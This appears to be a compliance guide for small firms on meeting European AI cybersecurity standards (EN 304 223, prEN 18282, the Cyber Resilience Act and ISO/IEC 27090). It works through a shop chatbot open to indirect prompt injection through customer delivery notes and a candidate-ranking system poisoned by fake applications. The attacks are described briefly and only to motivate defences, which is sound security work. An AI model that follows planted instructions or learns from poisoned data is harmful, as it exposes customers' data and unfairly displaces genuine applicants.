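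It is uncertain whether prEN 18282 will be ready in time. CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's original deadline of April 2025 for the AI Act standards and then a second one in August 2025. The draft went out to the national bodies for comment in May 2026, more than eight months later than planned. In Lithuania, for instance, the comment period ran from 15 May to 14 July. A catalogue entry from about that time listed 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

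If that date holds, and the Commission takes as long to cite the standard as it did to cite EN 18286, the presumption of conformity would be available in mid-April 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have about seven and a half months to use it. That is tight for a small firm that waits for the final text before starting, and if the committee misses another date, the firm would have even less time.

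To save time, CEN and CENELEC may let the committee skip the usual formal vote on a standard if the national bodies respond positively at the comment stage. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee would then deal with their comments in the next version, which it would start preparing straight after publication. Early adopters would get legal certainty sooner, but they might be following a text with known faults and have to revise their work when the next version comes out.

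Until the standard is cited, a provider has to show for itself that it meets Article 15(5). The most economical way is probably to use the May 2026 draft as a checklist, since it follows the wording of the Article, and to record in the technical documentation which measures the firm chose and why. EN 304 223 and the new international guidance, ISO/IEC 27090, can support the argument, but none of these three documents creates a presumption of conformity. Under the AI Act, a provider could also get that presumption through common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing, or through certificates from EU cybersecurity schemes that it has cited for this purpose. A provider whose product also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act has another way to show compliance.

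### How the Cyber Resilience Act overlaps with Article 15

The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers "products with digital elements", which means software and connected hardware sold in the EU, whether or not they contain AI. Manufacturers must design them securely, supply security updates and handle reports of vulnerabilities. The act also covers the remote processing that an app or device depends on, but generally not services that customers reach only through a web browser. It excludes some products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices and cars.

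Most requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, as adopted in 2024, apply from 11 December 2027. But since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty includes products they sold before that date. A small software firm with an installable AI product may therefore already have a legal duty to report, more than a year before any high-risk rule in the AI Act applies to it.

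A high-risk AI system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. This rule comes from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. The Omnibus copied it into Article 42 of the AI Act, without changing its effect, so that providers would be more likely to see it.

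This route works only if the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity, the signed statement that a product meets the law, shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. The essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act cover matters such as secure default settings, access control and updates, so the provider of a high-risk system still needs an analysis of poisoning, evasion and the other AI-specific attacks to support the declaration. The route also does not cover Article 15's requirements on accuracy and robustness. It does save the provider from compiling a second file of evidence on conventional cybersecurity, which prEN 18282 leaves out, so the two texts complement each other.

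The high-risk rules for Annex III start on 2 December 2027, nine days before the main body of the Cyber Resilience Act. A provider that wants to use this route from the first day therefore has to be ready for both by then.

### The international standards

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, after about four years of work, as guidance for organisations of all types and sizes that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, a specialist's commentary, the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. It has about a page on each, describing the attack, its possible effects on the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex links the attacks to stages in a system's life and to the assets at risk.

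A small firm can therefore use it as a reference for the threat analysis that EN 304 223 requires. ISO27001security points out that it largely ignores accidents, bugs and insiders. The omission of insiders matters in a small office, where one person may hold every password. prEN 18282 has a similar limit because Article 15(5) concerns unauthorised third parties. A firm has to guard against dishonest or careless employees through its conventional cybersecurity.

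ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 set requirements for how an organisation is run, including who is responsible, how it assesses risk, and how it checks and corrects its own work. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general, and ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, covers the development and use of AI. An outside auditor can certify a firm against either. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, also lists ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for the bodies that audit firms against ISO/IEC 42001.

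Certification to ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 is worth the money for a small firm only if a customer demands it. If the customer will accept either, ISO/IEC 27001 does more for security because it covers the accounts, backups and suppliers that an AI system depends on. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a wider range of concerns, including security and a system's effects on the people it makes decisions about.

### China, Singapore and Japan

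Singapore's guidelines are the closest to the European baseline. Its Cyber Security Agency issued *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures and examples. Like EN 304 223, the guidelines cover a system from planning to the end of its life, and they are voluntary.

Japan's *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries first published in April 2024, are broader and less detailed on security. They are not binding. They address developers, providers and business users of AI, and security is one of their ten principles, which also include fairness and transparency. A firm that already follows EN 304 223 will find few additional security tasks in them, though it may have to explain its work to Japanese customers under different headings.

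China's binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment and a filing with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. The standard is voluntary, as the prefix GB/T indicates, but it describes what a provider is expected to show, so a firm preparing a filing would be unwise to ignore it.

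The Chinese term *anquan* means both "security" and "safety", and the standard uses it to cover both. Many of its requirements concern unlawful or harmful content in training data and in the model's answers. A European firm that expects something like EN 304 223 from the English title will find more about what the model may say and less about attackers.

| Document | Purpose | Force | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
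| ISO/IEC 27090 | Explain AI-specific attacks and defences | Voluntary guidance | Any organisation that develops or uses AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Manage AI responsibly across an organisation | Voluntary, with certificates | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Manage information security | Voluntary, with certificates | Any organisation, with or without AI |
| Singapore's guidelines | Secure AI systems throughout their life | Voluntary | Mainly organisations adopting AI |
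| Japan's guidelines | Promote responsible use of AI | Voluntary | Developers, providers and business users |
| China's Interim Measures | Control public generative AI services | Binding | Services to the public in mainland China |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Set basic requirements for those services | Voluntary in form | Providers of those services |

### Duplication, conflict and selling in two markets

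Management system standards overlap the most. A provider of high-risk AI could need EN 18286 for the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 for one customer and ISO/IEC 27001 for another. All three call for assigned responsibilities, written procedures, internal checks and a way to correct mistakes. The overlap is partly a matter of choice. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) from ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reported that the European committee on AI declined in 2024 to develop two key standards for the AI Act jointly with ISO and IEC. There was a case for this, since an international standard may not match the duties in one EU law. As a result, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate brings no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and a firm that holds one has to check separately what EN 18286 adds.

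The number of texts is also growing. By July 2026, according to Portail Qualité, the European committee had published 18 documents on AI and had 35 in progress, while its international counterpart had published 44 and had 48 in progress. CEN and CENELEC plan a guide to how the AI Act standards fit together, *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. It will contain no requirements, and following it will not give a firm a presumption of conformity. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that would let a firm satisfy the AI Act and a product law together. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but the Omnibus sets no delivery date.

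It is hard to find security requirements where obeying one text means breaking another. The texts mostly differ in their terms and scope. A small firm that fine-tunes a model and sells the result is a "developer" to ETSI and a "provider" under the AI Act, and could be both in Japan. EN 304 223 includes conventional measures such as access control, while prEN 18282 leaves them out, so a file that is complete for one has gaps or unnecessary pages under the other. The biggest practical conflict is likely to involve China, where content rules may force a firm to run a separately filtered or trained version of its model, which would need its own security tests.

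A firm selling in two markets can avoid much repetition by keeping one inventory of its systems, one threat analysis and one set of test results, and labelling each entry with the clauses it answers. The parts that it has to repeat are mostly formal:

| Markets | Work the firm can do once | Work it has to do separately |
|---|---|---|
| EU and Britain | Everything in EN 304 223 | For high-risk systems, the EU documentation and declaration |
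| EU and United States | Threat analysis, controls and tests | EU legal documents; a summary under NIST's headings if an American customer wants one |
| EU and Singapore | Most security measures, using ETSI's mapping | EU legal documents |
| EU and Japan | Most security measures | EU legal documents; an explanation under the Japanese principles |
| EU and China | Conventional cybersecurity and part of the threat analysis | Content checks on training data and answers, the Chinese assessment and filing, and EU legal documents |

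A firm that enters a market with a different language may face the added cost of repeating some security tests, even where the requirement is identical. A test of whether a chatbot resists hidden instructions in English reveals little about how it handles them in Japanese or Chinese.

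## Meeting the ETSI baseline with a small team

EN 304 223 is 16 pages long, and its provisions, the numbered clauses that a firm has to work through, fill only six of them. ETSI lists 72 provisions under the 13 principles and five phases, of which 49 contain "shall" and the other 23 only "should". The earlier technical specification had the same total (ETSI, 2025). The numbering also stayed the same, so a firm can still use guidance written for the specification.

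| Phase | Principle | Provisions with "shall" | With only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | 8 | 1 |
| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | 5 | 1 |
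| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | 6 | 0 |
| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | 1 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | 2 | 0 |
| | Total | 49 | 23 |

Most of the work comes before launch, since design and development account for 57 of the 72 provisions. A firm whose assistant is already running has to go back and meet them. The requirements after launch are lighter. For example, three of the four provisions on monitoring are only recommendations.

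The count slightly understates the work, because one provision can contain several tasks. Provision 5.2.2-5, for example, requires developers and system operators to create, test and maintain two separate plans. Four of the 49 requirements also include a recommendation in the same clause, so a firm that makes its own checklist should copy the full wording.

### Who has to do what

ETSI divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups. Besides developers and system operators, there are three others:

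- Data custodians control who may use the data and look after its integrity.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system.
- Affected entities are other people and technologies. ETSI describes them as "not directly affected", which presumably means indirectly affected.

One organisation can hold several roles. A firm that fine-tunes a model and runs it in its own business is both a developer and a system operator, so the provisions for both roles apply. About ten requirements name developers alone, including those on separate development environments and on records of public training data. A similar number mainly concern operators.

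A firm may become a developer without modifying the model. For example, an imaginary online shop for bicycle parts has twelve staff, none of them a security specialist. Its web developer has built a customer-support assistant that uses a hosted model through the supplier's API (a connection that lets one program use another). The assistant uses the shop's help pages to answer questions and looks up orders in its database. Customers can ask for a person at any time, and whoever takes over sees the conversation beside the order.

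The shop wrote the system prompt and the code around the model, so it has created an AI system and is a developer as well as an operator, even though it did not train anything. The supplier is also a developer, because it created the model. The shop is a data custodian as well, because its owner decides who may see the order data. The standard does not specify how much adaptation makes a firm a developer, so it is less clear whether a firm that buys a ready-made assistant and only changes its settings counts as one.

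### The guides to the standard

Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025) reported that ETSI would publish a practical guide for SMEs and others, with case studies. That guide, ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025), is more than four times as long as the standard and gives examples for each provision under four scenarios. One scenario, a chatbot built on somebody else's model, includes the case of a small retailer whose chatbot tracks orders.

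The scenario that seems to suit the bicycle shop also covers a large enterprise, a hospital and a local council. Its advice on training is written for companies with a chief information security officer, risk officers and an IT operations team. Less demanding suggestions often appear under the scenario for a small organisation that develops its own open model, so a small firm with a chatbot should read the entries for both scenarios under each provision.

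The guide grew out of the British *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the government commissioned from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at Kainos. The British guide uses the same four scenarios and stresses that a firm can meet the provisions in other ways. For a small team, the most useful sentence in both guides is probably the definition of "regularly", which depends on risk and can mean every day for a dangerous system or once a year for a harmless one.

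ETSI also planned a report, TR 104 159, that would apply the principles to generative AI. IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* listed the report's main subjects as deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, so the report may not help much with prompt injection.

### Inventory and threat analysis

The principles are in a poor order to work through, because the standard begins with staff training, and nobody can explain a system's risks before listing its components.

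Provision 5.2.1-1 requires a comprehensive inventory of assets, including how they depend on and connect to each other. For the bicycle shop, a spreadsheet with about a dozen rows would be enough to list the model and its version, the supplier account, the API key (the password that the shop's software uses to reach the model), the system prompt, the help pages, the order database and the main software libraries. Each row needs the item's owner, location and connections. The connections column is the most useful for security because it shows which other items a hidden instruction could reach.

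The firm then works through the inventory to model threats, which means identifying who might attack the system, how, and with what result. Under provision 5.1.3-1, developers and operators "shall" analyse threats and manage the risks, but the second half of the provision, on regular reviews and AI-specific attacks, uses only "should". A firm that considered only stolen passwords could arguably claim to have met the requirement, even though it had ignored the AI-specific attacks that are the main reason for having an AI standard.

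A small team could hold one meeting of two or three hours. The owner and the web developer go down the inventory and write beside each row what an outsider could make the assistant do, what the shop would lose and what they will do about it. In the bicycle shop, they might notice that delivery notes are a route for indirect prompt injection, because customers write them and the assistant reads them from the database. For small organisations, ETSI suggests reusable templates in free drawing tools.

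A firm has to revisit the analysis whenever it introduces or changes a setting that brings new security risks (5.1.3-1.1), though one added line should be enough for a minor change.

The same document can begin with the system's purpose, because provision 5.1.2-1 requires a firm deciding whether to create an AI system to assess in writing the business need, the risks and the ways to reduce them. ETSI advises chatbot builders to ask whether a simpler tool would do. The shop may not need a language model for order tracking, since a form that accepts an order number and an email address would answer most customers' questions. Disconnecting the chatbot from the database would remove more risk than any safeguard on that connection.

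### Permissions and data

If the shop keeps the connection, permissions deserve more time than anything else. Under 5.1.2-6, an AI system shall have only the access to other systems that its function requires, and the firm has to assess the risk. The web developer has connected the assistant through the website's database account, which can read and change every order. Anyone who manipulates the assistant can therefore get access to the whole customer list.

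At minimum, the model needs a separate account with read-only access to the few fields that customers ask about. Ordinary code should check who the customer is and fetch that one order before the model sees anything. The model may still follow a planted instruction, but it can then reveal only that order. ETSI suggests listing every connection with its permissions and asking a security specialist what harm each could do. A firm without a specialist could pay for an hour of one's time to answer just this question.

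Developers also have to manage the risk from functions that a model has but the system does not need (5.1.3-1.2). If the supplier's model accepts images and speech, the shop can switch both off in an afternoon.

The provisions on data overlap with this. They require the shop to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access (5.2.1-4) and to check and sanitise data and inputs (5.2.1-4.1). At a minimum, it could encrypt stored conversations, limit the length of messages, and strip hidden characters and code from text before the model reads it. Input filters stop clumsy attacks but will not reliably stop a well-phrased request, so they should not replace narrow permissions.

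### Logs, incidents and recovery

System operators have to keep logs. ETSI advises chatbot operators to record details such as times, session numbers and response times, to keep them for a year, and to avoid storing full conversations unless they are anonymous or needed for troubleshooting. This protects customers' privacy but makes attacks harder to investigate, because the logs don't show what an attacker typed. A reasonable compromise for a small firm is to keep full conversations for a few weeks, with restricted access and a sentence in the privacy notice, and to keep the other details for longer. Somebody should read a sample of the logs every month.

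Three provisions deal with things going wrong. A firm has to create, test and maintain an incident plan and a recovery plan for the AI system (5.2.2-5), and operators have to adapt their disaster recovery plans to attacks on AI (5.2.1-3). They should also be able to restore the system to a state they know to be good (5.2.1-3.1). Nothing in the text prevents a firm from putting all of this in one document of two pages. It needs to cover:

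- how to switch the assistant off, and who may do it outside working hours
- what customers see in the meantime
- how to replace the API key and the database password
- where to find the last good version of the prompt and help pages
- whom to tell, including the supplier and any customers affected

ETSI's chatbot example includes a second model supplier, already connected, as a backup, which is more than the bicycle shop needs. The guide also accepts prewritten replies as a fallback, and the shop can rely on its staff. The plan still needs a test, and the easiest is to switch the assistant off on a quiet morning and time how long it takes to restore.

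### Updates, user information and disposal

The supplier of a hosted model decides when to update it. Developers shall provide security updates where possible (5.4.1-1), and shall have a contingency plan for when they cannot (5.4.1-1.1). The shop's plan can be to switch the system off. The shop still has to update its own code and libraries. In ETSI's guide, the example deadlines for a chatbot builder are 48 hours to fix critical vulnerabilities, 14 days for moderate ones and 30 days for minor ones. A firm with only one web developer may want to promise longer deadlines or arrange holiday cover.

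Operators and developers also have to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3). The shop could keep about thirty test messages, some ordinary questions and some attempts to access another customer's order, and send them again whenever the model changes. ETSI accepts published evaluations as an alternative, but these would not test the shop's own prompt or database.

The standard requires the shop to tell end-users about a model update before it happens, and in an accessible way (5.2.3-4). The guide's example is a month's notice and a chance to try the new version. The shop can't offer that if its supplier gives it less than a month's notice, but the standard doesn't require a full month or a trial.

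Several other provisions concern telling users where and how the system uses and stores their data, how to use the system properly, how it can fail, which threats the developer could not remove and what users must not do with it. A single page linked from the chat window could cover all of this for customers, with a shorter note for staff. Both should give specific instructions, such as "Do not type card numbers here", rather than a general paragraph on responsible use.

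A firm that retires a system shall involve its data custodians and securely delete the data and configuration (5.5.1-2). The shop can already write a checklist covering conversations, prompts, API keys, the database account and whatever the supplier has stored. Old keys and accounts are easy to forget because leaving them active doesn't break anything.

### Where effort can vary and where it cannot

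None of the 72 provisions mentions number of staff, turnover or number of users, but a few let a firm adjust its effort. System operators may weigh "the cost of implementation" when they choose controls (5.1.3-1.3). Developers must put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights (the parameters) could be confidential (5.2.1-4.2).

Neither clause gives a small firm much relief. The cost clause covers controls that operators choose after their own analysis, and does not excuse them from the analysis or from other provisions. It also applies only to operators, so a firm that is both operator and developer can't use it to avoid a developer's duty. The clause on proportionate protections is little help to a firm with no training data or weights of its own.

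ETSI also removed some flexibility between the specification and the final standard. The specification required firms to update training "where necessary" and to apply "appropriate" controls to an API offered to outsiders. The standard omits both qualifiers. The practical difference is small, but firms have less room to argue that they needn't comply with these provisions.

Three requirements are fixed whatever the size of the firm:

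| Provision | What the text requires | A minimal version for the bicycle shop |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1.1 | AI security training tailored to staff roles | Half an hour for everyone, an extra session for customer-service staff, and a reading list and code reviews for the web developer |
| 5.2.2-3 | Dedicated environments for development and tuning, with technical separation | A test copy of the assistant with its own API key and invented orders |
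| 5.2.2-4 | A published vulnerability disclosure policy | A web page with an email address for reporting security flaws and a promise to reply |

ETSI specifies the kind of training required but not how long it must last. For developers in smaller organisations, it accepts coding guidelines, code reviews and mentoring. There is some reason to require at least this much, because many organisations, particularly those already using AI, reported minimal awareness of AI-specific risks during the consultation on the British code, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Aligning AI and Cybersecurity*.

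The requirement for separate environments fits a shop like this less well. ETSI justifies it mainly as a way to keep private training data out of the live system, and the shop has none. Separation is still worthwhile because a developer's experiments on the live assistant could affect real customers' orders. The guide's example disclosure policy for a small organisation promises a response within 48 hours. An address that nobody reads would be worse than none, since a researcher who gets no answer may publish the flaw.

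The guide adapts its methods to small organizations, which the standard does not do. It marks formal governance reviews and supply chain frameworks as "not applicable to small organizations", and lets a small team describe its risk assessment on a wiki page. In each case the provision still applies, and the guide waives only one way of meeting it. The guide is also only advice, and the standard lists it among documents not required for conformance, so a customer who asks for proof could expect more than the guide suggests.

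### Sorting the provisions for the bicycle shop

The shop already uses two-step login, makes daily backups and keeps its code, prompt and help pages under version control, which records every change. It keeps no record of conversations once they end, has no written plans and has never trained its staff in security. On these assumptions, the 72 provisions fall into the following groups.

| Category | Provisions | Of which "shall" | Which ones |
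|---|---|---|---|
| Done already | 7 | 3 | 5.1.2-1.1, 5.1.2-3, 5.1.4-1, 5.1.4-2, 5.2.1-2, 5.2.1-3.1, 5.2.4-3 |
| New work | 53 | 38 | All the others |
| Supplier's work | 6 | 3 | 5.2.1-4.2, 5.2.4-2, 5.2.4-2.1, 5.2.5-3, 5.4.1-1, 5.4.1-3 |
| Not applicable | 6 | 5 | 5.2.3-2, 5.2.3-2.1, 5.2.3-2.2, 5.2.4-1.2, 5.4.2-3, 5.5.1-1 |

Version control covers most of the provisions the shop already meets, because it records changes to the prompt, the help pages and the choice of model. The owner helped plan the assistant, which meets the provision on consulting the data custodian. Staff can also take over a conversation and check an answer against the order.

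The supplier is responsible for surprisingly little. It protects the model's weights, documents the public training data, fixes the model and should share its test results. The shop is responsible for everything else about the assistant, although it built only a thin layer on top of the model. A firm that uses a hosted model avoids the most technical work but still has to do nearly all the paperwork.

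Most of the provisions that do not apply depend on a condition the shop does not meet. Three concern poorly documented models, and the shop chose a well-documented one. It does not share model components, so it has no hashes to publish, and it has no model or training data to transfer. It also cannot monitor the internal states of a model that runs on somebody else's computers.

ETSI's guide confirms part of this sorting. Its chatbot entries mark the hashes as not applicable and take no action on internal states because another party runs the model. In two places, however, the guide led to a stricter result than the wording of the standard alone:

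- Provision 5.1.2-5 concerns whether a system's use suits the sensitivity of the data it was trained on, which looks like the supplier's business. The guide has the chatbot's owner review its uses and access rules with the data custodian, so it counts as new work.
- Provision 5.2.2-2 applies to developers who offer an API to outsiders, and the shop offers only a chat window. The guide recommends limiting the rate of requests to web pages as well, since an attacker could use the chatbot to get at the model behind it. A limit also protects the shop from a large bill, because suppliers usually charge by use.

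The guide is too lenient on provision 5.4.2-4, which covers watching for changes in the chatbot's behaviour over time. It calls for no action because the model does not learn from users' prompts, but a hosted model can also change when its supplier replaces it. The shop should at least count how often customers give up on the assistant and ask for a person, a measure ETSI recommends elsewhere in the same guide. Provision 5.4.2-4 therefore appears under new work.

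### How long it might take

One document or change can satisfy several provisions, so the table groups the 53 provisions under new work into nine tasks. The hours are an illustration for this imaginary shop and do not come from a survey.

| Task | Provisions covered | Hours, first year | Hours, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and notes on the design | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Purpose, threat analysis and choice of controls | 6 | 10 | 4 |
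| Permissions, input checks, software libraries and test copy | 11 | 28 | 6 |
| Checks on the supplier and its contract | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Security tests | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| Logs and monthly reviews | 3 | 14 | 8 |
| Incident and recovery plan, disclosure policy and disposal checklist | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Information for users | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Staff training and reporting of risks | 6 | 14 | 9 |
| Total | 53 | 105 | 45 |

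The work takes about three working weeks in the first year, roughly half of it done by the web developer, and a little over one week in each later year. These figures exclude the fee for independent testing, which the standard recommends but does not require. The time could easily double for a firm that has no version control or must first explain its systems to a contractor.

A shop that can't spare three weeks at once should begin with the database account, which might take a day and limits the damage from almost every attack on the assistant. The off switch and the page for users could follow in the same week. Most of the provisions would still be unmet, so the shop could not yet claim to follow the standard, but it would have dealt with much of the risk.

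The shop's choices about the assistant would change the total hours more than efficient paperwork would. Buying a ready-made assistant might save about a quarter of the hours, because its maker would take over most of the developer's duties. Fine-tuning the model on old customer conversations would add hours, because the shop would then have confidential training data to protect and dispose of, and a model that might repeat one customer's details to another. Letting the assistant issue refunds by itself would add few provisions to the list, but the database account could no longer be read-only, and the shop would have to repeat its threat analysis and most of its tests.

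## Securing a high-risk system under the draft European standard

The bicycle shop's assistant is not high-risk, so the ETSI baseline is enough for it. A firm that provides a high-risk AI system also has to consider prEN 18282. Under its procedure, the provider describes the system's circumstances and assets, looks for vulnerabilities and threats, decides which risks are relevant, selects and tests measures, and documents the result.

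Only the contents list, introduction, scope and most of the definitions in the draft are free to read. They show the order of the steps and the limits of the draft, but not its detailed requirements. The safeguards and figures in the example below are therefore illustrations and do not come from the draft.

### What the Commission requested and what the draft covers

The Commission adopted its request for AI Act standards in May 2023, according to a Council of the European Union paper, and amended it in January 2025, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The request's eighth item concerned cybersecurity. BSI's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, the proposal for the new standard, quotes an early version that asked for measures to "prevent and control" attacks on AI-specific assets such as training data. The final AI Act replaces these two verbs with five,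 all of which the draft standard uses as headings.

The early version also covered attacks on the ordinary computers and networks an AI system runs on, and asked the committee to take account of the planned Cyber Resilience Act. CEN-CENELEC instead restricts the draft to AI-specific risks and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. The draft also does not replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or fundamental rights. It has no risk management system of its own, so the provider has to feed the results into the wider process that the AI Act requires.

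The draft aims for "appropriate cybersecurity resilience" rather than a guarantee against all attacks, on the grounds that nobody can eliminate every risk. This aim is realistic, and a successful attack should not by itself prove that a provider ignored the standard. But after an attack, the provider would need records showing that its measures were appropriate at the time.

CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft for high-risk systems, but the draft can also apply to others. A cautious customer could therefore ask for it in a contract for a low-risk system.

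### The steps in order

The contents list shows the whole procedure. The right-hand column puts the clause headings into plain words.

| Step | Clause | What the provider works out |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances and assets | 6 | How and where the system operates, and what needs protection |
| Vulnerabilities | 7 | Which AI-specific weaknesses it has |
| Threats | 8 | Which attacks could exploit them |
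| Relevant risks | 9 | Which risks need action and which are acceptable |
| Measures | 10 | What to do about each kind of attack |
| Verification and testing | 11 | Whether the measures work |
| Documentation | 12 | What to record |

Two terms could mislead readers familiar with EN 304 223. In the draft, an "operator" is anyone with a role under the AI Act, including the provider, the importer and the distributor, a much wider group than ETSI's system operators. The draft also distinguishes a system's "environment", its structural and long-term conditions, from its "circumstances", which are short-term and specific to a situation. For example, a public application form is part of the environment, while a rush of applications after an advertisement is a circumstance.

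The draft puts vulnerabilities before threats. This order suits a small firm, which usually knows its own system better than its attackers, but the firm may list only the weaknesses it has already noticed. Annex A gives examples of both vulnerabilities and threats. Annex D, which covers AI-specific assets, is a sensible place to start an inventory. It is at most two pages long and is normative, meaning that it is part of the requirements and not just advice.

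### A company that ranks job applicants

Suppose the software company described earlier has twenty staff, including six programmers but no security specialist. It sells sixty employers in the EU a system that ranks job applicants. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists automated candidate ranking among typical high-risk uses, so the company is the provider of a high-risk system.

Applicants fill in a form, and the model ranks them on fields such as experience, skills and qualifications. Every three months the company retrains the model on the latest 50,000 applications. It treats applicants whom recruiters invited to interview as good examples and everyone else as bad ones.

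A dishonest CV-coaching business could exploit this. It invents 300 excellent applicants, gives them all the same made-up certificate and applies in their names to several employers. Recruiters invite most of these fake applicants to interview. At the next retraining, the model learns to link the certificate with success, and the business then sells the certificate to real applicants.

This is data poisoning. The false applications make up only 0.6% of the training data, but the 2025 experiments on language models suggest that the company should not assume the genuine ones will cancel out their effect. A ranking model works differently from a language model, so an attacker may need a different number of examples.

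In the first step, the company notes that anyone can apply, nobody checks whether applicants exist, and retraining is automatic. Its assets include the past applications, the retraining program, the model and the recruiters' decisions. The attacker is manipulating those decisions, which the company could easily overlook because they come from its customers' daily work.

The vulnerability is that the retraining program accepts every application as genuine. This fits the draft's definition of an operational vulnerability, which is a weakness in the environment, configuration or use of a system. The model works as designed, so a programmer who looked only for faults in the model would miss this weakness. The threat is the coaching business, which has a motive and needs little money or skill.

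Deciding whether the risk is relevant is harder, because the draft contains two definitions of risk. "Cybersecurity risk" combines the size of a loss or disruption with its probability, and a note links it to harm to an organisation. "Risk" on its own comes from the AI Act and combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this attack, the company loses almost nothing at first and its system keeps running. The attack harms genuine applicants, who drop down the list and may lose the chance of a job.

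A company that used only the first definition could dismiss the attack as minor. It would then have trouble with the companion draft, prEN 18228. That draft, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and excludes risks faced by organisations. The safest course is to record both the harm to the organisation and the harm to people for every threat.

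The company judges that the attack is possible and its effects serious, so it decides to act. It also sets a limit of five places, in a list of 100, on how far a false certificate may raise an applicant.

### Five kinds of measure against data poisoning

The draft defines a "measure" as any technical or organisational action against an identified risk. There are five kinds of measure, and the definitions of two are free to read. To "detect" is to identify an attack or attempted attack, during training or later. A "control" limits, contains or manages the consequences over time, so that the system can keep running at an acceptable level of risk. This is narrower than the usual meaning, which covers any safeguard. The other three definitions are in the paid text, so the table uses the everyday meanings of those words.

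| Kind of measure | Purpose | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Stop the attack from succeeding | Leaves out of the training data anyone who was invited to interview but never replied; accepts new qualifications only after a member of staff has checked that they exist |
| Detect | Notice an attack or attempt | Before each retraining, lists qualifications that have suddenly become common; compares how the old and new models rank the same 200 applications |
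| Respond | Act on the alarm | Stops the retraining, returns to the previous model and tells the employers affected |
| Resolve | Remove the cause | Deletes the false applications, retrains the model from clean data and closes the gap that let them in |
| Control | Limit the damage that remains | Caps how far any one qualification can raise an applicant; shows recruiters a few lower-ranked applicants chosen at random |

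The first preventive measure is the cheapest and probably the most effective, because invented applicants do not attend interviews. It also removes some genuine applicants who had found another job, but a company with 50,000 applications can accept this loss. However, an attacker could hire people to reply, or use a real but rare qualification instead of a made-up one, so the company also needs the other kinds of measures.

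Responding to an attack is easy to confuse with resolving it. The company can respond within minutes by returning to the previous model, which protects the next applicants, but the false applications are still in the database and will poison the next version. Deleting them does not repair a model already trained on them. To resolve the attack, the company has to retrain that model, which is possible only if it has kept dated copies of its training data. Since these copies contain personal details, it also has to work out how long data protection law allows it to keep them.

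Small firms are most likely to leave out "control" measures, because these are meant for cases where the other measures have partly failed. CEN-CENELEC explains "control" as "impact limitation" in one heading on model poisoning. The random sample of lower-ranked applicants is one example. It does not stop the attack, but some of the people pushed down the list still reach a recruiter, who has reason to complain if they seem stronger than those at the top.

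### The resulting record

The draft's documentation clause has separate parts for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and testing, and instructions for use. The company's entry for this threat could fit on one page:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Public form, no identity check, automatic retraining every three months |
| Vulnerability | Retraining program treats all applications as genuine |
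| Threat | Outsider plants a false qualification through invented applicants |
| Risk | Possible; low cost to the company, serious for displaced applicants; not acceptable without measures |
| Measures | The actions and checks chosen under each of the five kinds, each with a named person responsible |
| Test | 300 false applications added to a copy of the data; certificate holders rose two places; limit is five |
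| Remaining risk | A rare but genuine qualification might still work; managing director accepts this until the next retraining |
| Instructions for use | Employers should report applicants who appear not to exist |

In the last row, customers do some of the work, because only they find out that an applicant does not exist. If the company never tells them what to look for, it has to rely entirely on its own statistics for detection.

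The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a heading about links to the other steps, which suggests that an outsider should be able to trace each measure back to the weakness it addresses. A spreadsheet with one row per threat is enough for a company of twenty people. An entry like the one above might take a day to write, and a company that trains its own model could easily have a dozen. Much of the first column can come from the inventory that EN 304 223 requires.

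### Whether Principle 3 helps a small provider

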